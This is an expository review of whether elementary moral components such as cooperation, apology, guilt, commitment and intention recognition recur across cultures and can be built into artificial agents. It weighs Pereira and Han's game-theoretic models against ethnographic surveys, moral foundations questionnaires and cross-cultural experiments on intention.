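# Elementary components of group morality: cooperation, apology and acknowledged intention in human and artificial agents

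## The proposal and the concepts it uses

Group morality is the set of rules and capacities that let the members of a group live and work together. People keep promises, apologise when they break them, forgive or refuse to, and judge each other partly by what they think the other person meant to do. Theologians and philosophers have often derived these practices from something more basic, such as a divine command or a principle of reason. Some researchers instead treat a moral system as an assembly of a few parts, and study what each part does for a group without first settling which doctrine is right. Each part is called a moral component. It is a capacity or practice, such as apology, that according to the proposal recurs in most moral systems, and that an engineer could in principle build into a machine.

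Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, has worked on this idea for years, much of the time with The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and more recently with António Barata Lopes, who teaches philosophy. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), a summary of that work, Pereira, Han and Lopes describe egoism and altruism, commitment, guilt, apology with forgiveness, and counterfactual thinking as "basic elements in most moral systems". They infer that their conclusions hold regardless of people's culture.

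In this literature, cooperation means accepting a loss so that another agent or the group benefits. An agent is altruistic if it will do this and egoistic if it won't. A commitment is an intention that an agent declares before acting, with an agreed penalty for breaking it. Guilt, in the models, is a penalty that a wrongdoer imposes on itself. A costly apology is one in which the wrongdoer gives something up, usually as compensation to the injured party. Forgiveness means going back to cooperation after a wrong instead of retaliating or leaving. Counterfactual thinking means asking what one would have done differently, knowing what one knows now.

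The list varies from text to text. *Is It Possible to Program Artificial Emotions?* (Pereira and Lopes, 2020) adds shame and honour, while *Evolutionary Machine Ethics* (Han and Pereira) includes revenge and the ability to recognise intentions. Pereira and colleagues give no test for what belongs on the list, so it is hard to say how small the set is.

In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira argues that every ethical construct contains something universal. He takes it as sufficient evidence that human beings evolved in a common natural environment, with common biological needs and roughly common difficulties in meeting them. Religions and cultures express mechanisms such as guilt, shame and apology in different ways. Pereira and Lopes read Catholic doctrine this way, almost as the rules of a game in which the player starts in debt through original sin, confesses, receives absolution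 and plays again.

That argument does not establish cultural generality, because a common problem can have several solutions. A village that fines thieves may reduce theft as much as one that makes them apologise. The 2021 overview contains no new results, and the models behind it include strategies and payoffs but not cultures. Cultural generality is therefore an assumption of the programme and has to be checked against records of actual societies.

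### Doctrine or emergence

Pereira and colleagues distinguish two ways to model the morality of a group. A top-down modeller starts from principles they consider fundamental. For example, a theory of rationality might constrain an "ethical" module, which then steers the rest of the system towards goals such as prudence or safety. A bottom-up modeller builds in no such principle, but creates a population of agents that follow different strategies, lets them interact and copy one another, and sees which strategies survive.

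They prefer the bottom-up approach. They argue that imitating people's most common answers to moral dilemmas could preserve people's mistakes, since consensus is not a reliable guide to what is right. They also expect that applying Kantian or egalitarian principles would make emerging injustices worse, but they give no argument for this.

In bottom-up modelling, the modeller still chooses the payoffs and the available strategies in advance, and decides that a population full of cooperators is a good outcome. The result is a fact about which strategies win a game of that design. Stenseke, in a thesis on moral machines, uses "bottom-up" differently, to mean that developers should attend closely to the human practices in which a machine will operate. They could do that without simulating any evolution.

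The components are part of a larger research programme, which Pereira and Saptawijaya divide into two realms in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*. In the individual realm, they use logic programs to model how one agent judges an act permissible. In the collective realm, norms emerge in populations. The components belong to the collective realm, where apology and commitment mainly matter. Pereira describes the problem of morality there as securing a common advantage when each member could simply do what it wants for itself.

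### Why the substrate is supposed not to matter

The case for machines rests on functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. Pereira, in *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, traces this view to Alan Turing's work on computation. The same program can run on physically different computers, and below a certain level of analysis their differences are irrelevant as long as the result is the same. The corresponding thesis about minds, called multiple realisation, is that beings with different physical constitutions can be in the same mental state. Pereira's "universal functionalism" extends this thesis to all moral agents, whether "silicon-based, biological, extra-terrestrial or otherwise".

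The models treat emotions in the same way. They define guilt as a running count of offences, a threshold, and a loss of payoff that the agent takes once the count reaches the threshold, a definition that refers to neither a body nor a feeling. Pereira expects such work to show that guilt can serve as a moral emotion without a human-like body or any other particular kind of body.

If guilt is just this role, then a machine can have it almost by definition. Critics of functionalism reject the definition. Even for those who accept it, whether a machine can fill the role is partly an empirical question, because the role includes guilt's effect on others. For example, a person who forgives a remorseful friend may not forgive a program that deducts points from its own score.

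### Four claims

The proposal combines four claims:

1. The components are general across cultures.
2. Researchers can describe them without adopting a religious or philosophical doctrine.
3. The components sustain cooperation and hold groups together.
4. They work in any substrate, in silicon as well as in living tissue.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, apology might repair cooperation wherever people practise it but be absent from some societies, and guilt might exist in every human culture but serve no useful purpose in software. The models are directly relevant to the claim about cooperation and only indirectly relevant to the others.

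### The games

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's result also depends on what others do. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. In the version that Pereira and colleagues use, each gets six years if both stay silent and eight if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets two years and the silent one gets ten. Each suspect therefore gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

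Points are easier to work with than years in prison. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled by letter: T = 2 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 1 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 0 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = −1 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. A player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other player receives 2. When both cooperate, each gives up 1 and receives 2, for a net gain of 1.

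These payoffs also avoid an oddity in the prison story, where the two sentences total twelve years whether neither suspect confesses or only one does. A pair who played repeatedly could therefore do as well by taking turns betraying each other as by always staying silent. In the table, mutual cooperation yields 2 points in total, while a one-sided betrayal yields only 1.

Repeating the game can change which strategy earns more. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, which makes ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 10 points each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. More generally, if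 another round follows with probability w, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player earns 1/(1 − w) on average and constant defection earns 2, so cooperation earns more when w exceeds one half.

Tit-for-tat copes badly with noise, meaning mistakes in carrying out or perceiving an action. Suppose A intends to cooperate but defects by accident. In the next round, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A retaliates in the round after that, and so on. Until another mistake occurs, the two take turns earning 2 and −1, so each averages half a point per round instead of one. Pereira notes that a more generous version, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected, does better but doesn't remove the problem. The models therefore include apology and forgiveness as ways to stop an accident from leading to repeated retaliation.

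Researchers use the public goods game to study the many moral problems that involve more than two people. For example, four members might each start with 10 coins. Each member either puts all 10 into a common pot or keeps them. The experimenter then doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who kept their coins. If everybody contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each member ends with 20. If one holds back, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each share is 15, so the three contributors end with 15 and the free-rider with 25. If nobody contributes, all keep their 10. Each coin contributed produces two for the group but returns only half a coin to the member who contributed it.

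### How strategies spread

Classical game theory works out what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread in a population when successful ones are copied, without assuming that players are rational. Han and Pereira describe two interpretations of this copying. Players may imitate those who earn more, which is social learning, or high earners may leave more offspring while random removal keeps the population size fixed. The proposal covers both the spread of habits or ideas through imitation and the spread of genes through reproduction.

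In a common imitation rule, player A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen player B and adopts B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is B's payoff minus A's and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. With β = 1 and a gap of one point in B's favour, A switches about 73% of the time. A can also copy a less successful player, as people sometimes do. Players occasionally switch to a random strategy as well, which is called mutation and allows a strategy that has died out to return.

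In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, players from a large population meet at random, and a share x of them cooperates. A cooperator earns x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 on average, and a defector earns 2x. The defector always earns one point more, so copying reduces cooperation whatever the starting mix, and the average payoff falls with it from 1 towards 0.

The repeated game has a different outcome. If a share y of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with ten rounds on average and no noise, tit-for-tat earns 10y − (1 − y) = 11y − 1 and constant defection earns 2y. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more whenever y is above one ninth. Below that share it tends to die out, although in a small population mutation and luck can raise it above the threshold.

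Cooperation spreads in that example without apology, guilt or commitment. So when a simulated population does better with apology than without it, the simulation shows that apology can help under those payoffs and that rate of error, but not that groups need it. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the capacities they model are "necessary" for tasks such as detecting free-riders and false commitments, but simulations can't support that claim by themselves.

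### Cooperation and cohesion

Group cohesion is the degree to which members stay with their group, identify with it and trust it. Pereira and Lopes hold that social cohesion requires trust and commitment, and describe guilt as an emotion that builds cohesion and confidence among group members. But they propose no way to measure cohesion, and the evidence they cite for guilt concerns cooperation rather than cohesion.

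Either can exist without the other. Traders who dislike and distrust each other may cooperate for years under a contract with a stiff penalty, and a close family may be bad at sharing the housework. In the public goods game above, nobody can leave the group or feel part of it, so a rise in contributions does not by itself show whether members would stay if they had the choice.

Cooperation also differs from welfare, because the arrangements that produce it use resources. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each spent 1.2 points drawing up an agreement, both might cooperate as agreed and still finish at −0.2, below the zero they would have got by both defecting. The title of *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) refers to this possibility.

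### Declared and inferred intentions

Much of group morality depends on what people intended. An acknowledged intention is one that others can take into account, either because its holder declared it or because they inferred it. A roofer who signs a contract to finish by October, with a penalty for delay, has declared an intention. If a client hires the same roofer without a contract because the last five roofs were finished on time, the client has inferred the intention. Pereira and colleagues call commitment, such as the roofer's contract, the obverse of intention recognition, which is the ability to infer what another agent means to do from its past behaviour or other signs.

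A declaration of intention can be a lie, so its value depends on the penalty and on someone to enforce it, and drawing it up takes time or money. An inference needs neither the other party's consent nor a contract, but it can be mistaken, especially in a noisy setting where an accident looks like a betrayal. The two also affect each other. Pereira points out that a player who refuses to sign an agreement gives others a reason to expect defection.

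### What each kind of evidence can establish

Ethnographic records and questionnaires can show that a practice exists in many societies, though a single word such as "apology" may cover rather different practices. Cross-cultural experiments present people in several places with the same wrong and the same response to it, so differences in their judgements suggest an effect of culture, or sometimes of translation. A mathematical model can show that a component is enough to sustain cooperation under stated conditions, but classical models achieve their clarity by simplifying. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which describes simulations that use language models as agents, states that evolutionary game theory "reduces agents to fixed strategies and the world to a payoff matrix".

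Experiments with people can show that a promise or an apology changes behaviour, though the participants are usually strangers playing for small sums. Studies of actual groups can show whether members stay with a group and trust it, but cause and effect are harder to separate there. Experiments with artificial agents can show whether a component still works in agents without a human body or upbringing, at least for the systems and tasks tested. Philosophical argument can establish whether calling something a "wrong" or a "sincere apology" already presupposes a moral doctrine, which cannot be determined by counting cooperative moves.

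## Which components recur across cultures in ethnographic records and questionnaires

Pereira and colleagues assume that their components are general across cultures. The largest body of evidence on this comes from morality-as-cooperation, a separate research programme that Oliver Scott Curry developed at Oxford. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Like Pereira, they take the problems from game theory, but they list different solutions.

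They also use "cooperation" more broadly than Pereira does, to cover any interaction from which both sides can gain, including a quarrel that ends without a fight. When a weaker rival backs down from a stronger one, both avoid injury, so displaying strength and submitting both count as cooperative. The theory identifies seven types of problem and predicts that people everywhere will regard the behaviour that solves each one as morally good. The last column gives the number of societies, out of 60, in which Curry and colleagues found recorded evidence of this approval.

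| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can spread one's own | Helping family | 47 |
| People gain by acting together but have to coordinate | Helping one's group, adopting its conventions | 44 |
| One party to an exchange can take without giving | Returning favours, paying debts, avenging injuries | 43 |
| Rivals may injure each other in a contest | Showing strength, as in bravery | 32 |
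| The weaker rival needs a safe way out of the contest | Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Rivals want the same divisible resource | Dividing it | 9 |
| Somebody wants what another already holds | Respecting prior possession | 54 |

The theory allows exceptions only where one form of cooperation gets in the way of a larger one. On this view, loyalty among bank robbers is bad because it serves a crime against everybody else. For the same reason, an employee is right to disobey her boss to report a crime.

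### Sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested the prediction in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how a people lives). They used the archive's random sample of 60 societies from six world regions. Its compilers designed the sample to limit the problem that neighbouring societies copy each other's customs and so aren't independent cases. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived in each society for more than a year and knew the language.

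The researchers collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and added others through keyword searches. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had marked as relevant. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

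Before those discussions, agreement was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.58 overall. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing.

The final data contain 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval, and 961 of them are positive. The exception is from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs report that the Chuuk approve of respecting property, so no society on balance disapproved of any of the seven behaviours.

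I would not put much weight on the figure of 961 itself.

Coders treated a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Many of the paragraphs also describe the same societies, so it is better to count societies, and some behaviours are recorded in only a few. If a quarter of the world's societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine would still miss all of them about 8% of the time. The evidence on reciprocity is much stronger because it covers 43 societies. Even if only 7% of societies disapproved of reciprocity, a sample of that size would probably include at least one of them.

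On average, a society's records included approval of 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to sparse records, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive did tend to have approval recorded for more of the behaviours (a correlation of 0.43). This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show what people thought of the behaviours missing from their society's records.

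### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey with a program that counts words. They compiled lists of virtue and vice words for each of the seven values. For reciprocity, the virtue list includes "give-and-take" and "kept her promise", and the vice list includes "renege" and "free riders". They started with their own suggestions and those of five colleagues, then added related words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Finally, they removed mistakes, such as WordNet's synonyms for the anatomical sense of "member".

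The program calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that appeared on each list. It covered 9,653 paragraphs filed under ethics, from 256 of the archive's 331 societies. The other 75 had no such paragraphs.

Alfano and colleagues checked the program against the earlier hand-coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The two agreed about 80% of the time on whether a value was present, which is a poor score because each value is rare in the text. The hand coders had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs, so a program that marked every paragraph "absent" would have been right 94% of the time. The actual program detected 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 paragraphs in which the hand coders had found no family values, so fewer than one in five of its detections was correct. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

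These errors add up when the unit is a whole society, because one false detection is enough to count the value as present.

| Value | Hand-coded, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
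| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The heroism rows are not quite comparable, because the program counted generosity as well as bravery. The word percentages barely differ between the old and new societies, so Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overestimates by a similar amount in both, and infer that the true prevalence is also about the same. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and hand-coding some of the new societies would settle it.

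The program also doesn't distinguish praise from condemnation, so a paragraph that describes helping one's family as good gets the same score as one that describes it as bad. The larger study therefore adds evidence that moral talk about these subjects is widespread, but little evidence that people everywhere approve of the behaviour. It also isn't an independent replication, because it uses the same archive and shares an author with the first study.

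Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counter-examples. One ethnographer reports that the Navajo expect every debt to be repaid, while another reports that they recognise no moral obligation to reciprocate. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Some Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun encourage their children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between values rather than rejection of one. That interpretation fits the thefts, which display courage, better than it fits the !Kung, because no competing value seems necessary to explain why they give fighters no credit.

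### Where apology and intention would belong

Most of Pereira's components would fall under reciprocity. The codebook for the 60 societies lists fulfilling a contract, feeling guilt for failing to reciprocate, making amends for cheating, and forgiving people when they apologise. It also lists trusting someone, returning a favour, and seeking revenge. The coders gave a single answer for the whole category, so the 151 paragraphs that approve of reciprocity might mostly concern debts or revenge. The published totals don't show how many societies approve of apology. Curry and colleagues name forgiveness among the traits whose moral standing they did not investigate.

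Combining these behaviours hides the difference between revenge and forgiveness, which are rival responses to the same wrong. Older surveys that Curry and colleagues summarise found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge. People regard vengeance by the victim's kin as legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and as a moral duty in 38. In the 60-society material, Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies imposed an overwhelming obligation to take revenge, while others put group solidarity first. Reciprocity can therefore be universal even if societies differ greatly in how readily people forgive.

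Curry has also proposed that complex moral values, which he and his co-authors call "moral molecules", are combinations of simple ones. For example, filial piety combines family with deference, and honour combines reciprocity with heroism. Seven simple values can form 21 pairs, or 120 combinations if larger groups are also possible (the 128 subsets of seven values, minus the empty set and the seven single values). A short list could then generate a large moral vocabulary, as Pereira's proposal also requires.

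The researchers proposed a molecule for each of the 21 pairs, searched popular and scholarly writing for an example, and found one every time. This test is easy to pass, because somebody with all of human culture to search could probably find examples for most pairs of values on a quite different list. It would be more informative to ask independent judges to divide a set of moral concepts into parts and see whether they arrive at the same ones.

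On this scheme, apology might not be elementary. The 21 molecules include confession, which combines reciprocity with deference, and restitution, which combines reciprocity with property. A costly apology, in which a wrongdoer admits fault and pays compensation, resembles a combination of the two. Pereira instead treats apology as one of the basic parts. We can't use the ethnographic evidence to choose between these analyses, since both are compatible with finding apologies everywhere.

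Intention recognition is missing from the catalogue because Curry and colleagues looked for acts that people praise, and intention recognition is a capacity that people use, often without comment. Villagers may argue in every dispute about whether the damage was deliberate and still never tell an ethnographer that judging intent is virtuous. Curry and colleagues mention theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others, only as one of the means by which humans and other animals coordinate.

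*The theory of dyadic morality* offers a competing account, in which an act seems more immoral the more it appears to involve an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. If this is right, nearly every moral judgement involves reading intentions, whatever acts a society praises. Testing this across cultures requires experiments that vary the intention and hold the harm constant.

Records of praise also don't show whether praise affects cooperation. In *Separate and unequal*, a related 2026 experiment about individuals, participants read sentences such as "Dave failed to help a member of his family" and rated how willing they would be to tell that person a secret, trust him to settle a dispute, seek his advice or share a ride with him. Unlike a catalogue of values, such experiments can link a type of moral behaviour to people's willingness to deal with the person who did it.

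### Moral foundations theory

The best-known rival list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. The theory originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its proponents describe them as concerns that are available to people everywhere but that each culture develops differently, and have never insisted that the number is final.

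The two lists overlap on loyalty, authority and fairness. Moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for family, reciprocity, bravery or property. Curry and colleagues reject care as too general because it doesn't distinguish helping a child from helping a trading partner. They also reject purity because they see no connection to cooperation.

The evidence for the foundations comes mainly from questionnaires. Respondents rate statements, and researchers use factor analysis to identify which answers correlate. If people who agree strongly with one statement about loyalty also tend to agree with the other loyalty statements, the statements probably measure the same thing.

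Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the underlying concern in the same way in each group. Without enough of it, a difference in average scores has no clear meaning. For example, one loyalty item is the statement that it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. If people in two countries value loyalty equally, but in one of them "team player" sounds like advice for office workers, the average scores will still differ.

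A study in 27 countries concluded that the 20-item version of the original questionnaire could not support meaningful comparisons between them, and a comparison of Iran with the United States reached a similar conclusion. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD* reports the same five factors across 30 societies (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Both results could hold if answers fall into five groups everywhere but individual items carry different weight in different places. The same five foundations would then apply across cultures, but scores on them would not be comparable.

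Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, built a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations. Their three studies had 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 respondents. The questionnaire has six factors, because answers about fairness split into equality, which requires equal shares, and proportionality, which requires rewards to match contributions. Someone can care about both, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

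Atari and colleagues assessed comparability across 19 of the populations with a method called alignment, which looks for a solution in which most items behave similarly everywhere, without requiring every item to behave identically. They report that the questionnaire performs well across cultures. A scoping review from January 2026, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, also judges its measurement properties to be better than those of the original. Scores from the new version can thus support cautious comparisons between countries, but because comparability is only approximate, small differences do not justify ranking them.

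Some of its scales are also less consistent than others. *The immorality of too much money* (2025), which used the questionnaire in 20 nations, reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on one scale go together and should usually be at least 0.70. In Belgium, alpha was 0.88 for care and equality but 0.68 for proportionality and purity. In Argentina, it was also 0.68 for purity. Validation is still under way in some languages. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. The samples are also limited to people with enough education to complete an online survey, as the researchers acknowledge in Kara-Yakoubian's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). The questionnaire data therefore largely omit small-scale societies, which supply much of the ethnographic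 evidence.

The questionnaire would provide little evidence about Pereira's components even if it were perfectly comparable across cultures, because none of its six scales measures apology, guilt, forgiveness or the keeping of commitments. According to Curry and colleagues, the original version had no items on reciprocity. *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* (2025) relates the five original foundations to forgiveness, which it treats as separate from them.

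### Whether morality exceeds cooperation

People might praise cooperation everywhere and also moralise many other things. Curry defends the stronger view that *Morality is fundamentally an evolved solution to problems of social co‐operation*, which he proposed as the motion for a debate among anthropologists. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom replied that to establish this, one would have to show that people don't moralise other kinds of behaviour. He thinks they plainly do, and gives masturbation, bestiality and the treatment of corpses as examples.

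The 60-society study was not designed to settle this, because its coders looked only for the seven behaviours. They found evidence about these behaviours in 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs (22%). Some of the other paragraphs may have nothing to do with morality, but Curry and colleagues report that the material also included chastity, truth-telling, hard work, some forms of purity, and the conduct that gods and ancestors expect.

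They try to fit several of these cases into the theory. Infidelity breaks an exchange between partners, eloping defies the elders who arrange marriages, and a neglected corpse can spread disease. They argue that even judgments of violence depend on context, since people condemn an unprovoked punch but accept self-defence and punishment. This is a good reply because it predicts when people will condemn violence. Their suggestion that masturbation is shameful because it signals a failure to attract a mate is less convincing. Because the theory has seven values and lets one override another, a determined theorist could find a cooperative explanation for almost any rule.

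Bloom asked what would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues replied that they had searched for societies that reject one of the seven values and found none. This is a fair answer for the claim that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but it doesn't test the claim that morality contains nothing besides cooperation.

Purity rules are the hardest cases for morality-as-cooperation. Atari and colleagues cite earlier research among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so violated practices connected with "death pollution". A defender of morality-as-cooperation could classify the rule as respect for a parent, but that would replace the Brahmins' reason with a different one. In another comment on the 2019 paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian prohibition on killing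 cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and hunger. Curry and colleagues respond that people may see the cow as family or as a symbol of their group. Both explanations are possible, but they haven't been tested against the alternative that people simply hold the cow sacred.

The philosopher David Wong objects that morality also helps individuals order their motives around an ideal of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire grace in how someone performs a greeting or a mourning ritual, beyond anything the ritual does for cooperation. In reply, Curry and colleagues accept that a fulfilling life includes beauty and autonomy but hold that only its cooperative goals are moral. The disagreement is then partly about how to use the word "moral". *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It* warns against settling such questions by definition before gathering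 the evidence.

*Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) accepts that some moral concepts are universal, but argues that psychologists overlook concepts specific to one setting because they use existing theories like these to look for common patterns. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* derives moral categories from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment, without starting from a modern theory.

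Pereira's programme does not require Curry's strong claim to be true. Apology and commitment could be general across cultures even if purity has nothing to do with cooperation. But in that case the programme would describe only the parts of morality that govern cooperation within groups, and it would be too broad to call its components the basic parts of moral systems in general.

### Outsiders and the limits of the records

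Concern for outsiders is also hard to find in the catalogue. The codebook includes siding with one's group in a dispute and going to war to defend it, and describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues found ample praise for sharing and generosity, but they often could not tell whether the recipients were relatives, friends or people in general, so they left many of these cases uncoded. This may have excluded some of the best evidence for a morality that extends beyond the group.

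The property category shows that one general label can cover very different rules. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A society that respects the property rights of slaveholders and one that forbids slavery both count as approving of respect for property.

The sources are also selective. Ethnographers were not testing these theories, and recorded moral values when they happened to come up. Curry and colleagues conclude that their totals are probably too low, since a value may exist without being recorded. Common and unremarkable practices, such as apologising for a minor injury, are likely to go unrecorded. But selection can also inflate agreement. An ethnographer who writes "family loyalty" has already translated what people did or said into English moral language, so a coder who counts the phrase as approval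 is partly coding the ethnographer's interpretation.

The archive also organises its material by society, which makes disagreement within a society hard to see. Alfano and colleagues point out that it can't be used to compare the morals of young and old, men and women, or rich and poor. Their example of deference comes from a description of the ideal Zulu man and woman as obedient, submissive and respectful towards elders. If most of the people who gave that description were elders, it may not reflect what younger Zulu people thought.

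## Cross-cultural experiments on intention and apology

Ethnographers rarely noted how people judge accidents or what they expect an apology to contain, so the roles of intention and apology remain largely untested in their records. Experimenters can ask about both directly by telling people in several societies the same short story, or vignette, about a wrong and varying one detail, such as whether the wrongdoer acted on purpose.

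### Deliberate and accidental wrongs in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested what they call the strong moral intent hypothesis, that people everywhere take a wrongdoer's reasons into account in most moral judgements, especially about harm. Researchers had previously studied it mostly in Western industrialised societies and never in small non-Western ones.

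The 322 participants came from ten populations. Eight were small-scale societies that live by hunting and gathering, herding or gardening: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Sumatra, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

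Each participant heard four stories. The character acted deliberately in one and accidentally in another. The other two didn't mention intention but gave the character either a motive for the act (the stolen bag held valuables) or a reason to avoid it (the bag held nothing of value). The researchers combined these versions with four wrongs: hitting someone, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag and eating forbidden food. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what other people would think of the character. A motive affected the ratings about as much as an explicit intention, so the researchers pooled the stories into "high intent" and "low intent".

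Overall, high intent multiplied the odds of a rating one point harsher by about five. For example, if half the listeners rated an accident at least a certain level of harshness, about five in six would rate the deliberate version at least that harshly. By Barrett and colleagues' estimate, the multiplier would be between 3 and 8 in about two thirds of societies. Intention had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba and the Yasawans.

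The multiplier also varied with the kind of wrong. It was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The societies differed most over theft and hardly at all over the food taboo.

The results for a single wrong in a single society are uncertain. Each society had an average of 32 participants, so about 16 heard the high-intent version of a given wrong and 16 heard the low-intent version. Barrett and colleagues report that intention played little or no role in judgements of theft and poisoning among the Hadza, Himba and Yasawans, but samples this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The variation across all the stories is based on more data.

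In a second set of stories, one man always hit another, but his reason or excuse varied. People in every society judged him less harshly if he was defending himself, or if he hit someone to get at a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity or an honest mistake (he thought he was breaking up a fight, but the men were only playing) made judgments much less harsh in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but had no effect on Yasawa. A sincere belief in hitting weak people to toughen them up did not make judgments less harsh in any society.

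Barrett and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is false but that a weak one survives, on which reasons for acting play some role in every society. Their best evidence for the weak version is that people in all ten societies accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses. But a bystander can see an attacker or a fire without working out what anybody believes. Acceptance of insanity and mistake, the excuses that depend on a hidden state of mind, varied between societies. The results therefore clearly show only that all ten societies attend to the circumstances of an act, which is less than the intention recognition Pereira has in mind.

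In a 2016 blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to the study's method. He thought richer ethnographic detail would have made the study more interesting and cast serious doubt on whether its numbers were comparable across societies. He mentioned other serious weaknesses but declined to list them. His objection about comparability is fair, because the same story can describe different acts in different societies.

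### Why an honest mistake may not excuse

People who care equally about intentions can still disagree about whether to excuse someone who causes harm by mistake. In one scenario, a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. A listener who excuses him in the second case has to accept that he really believed this, think the belief was reasonable, and take the question to be about blame rather than about who will pay for the damage. Listeners can differ on any of these points, and Barrett and Saxe (2021) collect evidence on all three in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*

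Some listeners may not accept the man's account of what he believed. In parts of the Pacific, ethnographers have described opacity norms, which discourage people from speculating about what others think. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, speakers in legal disputes argue that only God could know a person's reasons. Yet Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit much more often than North American ones do, which suggests that they are interested in other people's minds. The linguistic anthropologist Alan Rumsey concludes that the norm makes people sceptical of what others say about their own intentions. A Ku Waru listener might therefore think that intention matters and still not believe the man at the well.

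Others may believe him but find him reckless. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think putting any substance in it is dangerous. Americans reason similarly in other cases. If a truck driver hits a nail that no one could have foreseen and injures a cyclist, they hold the driver more liable if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals.

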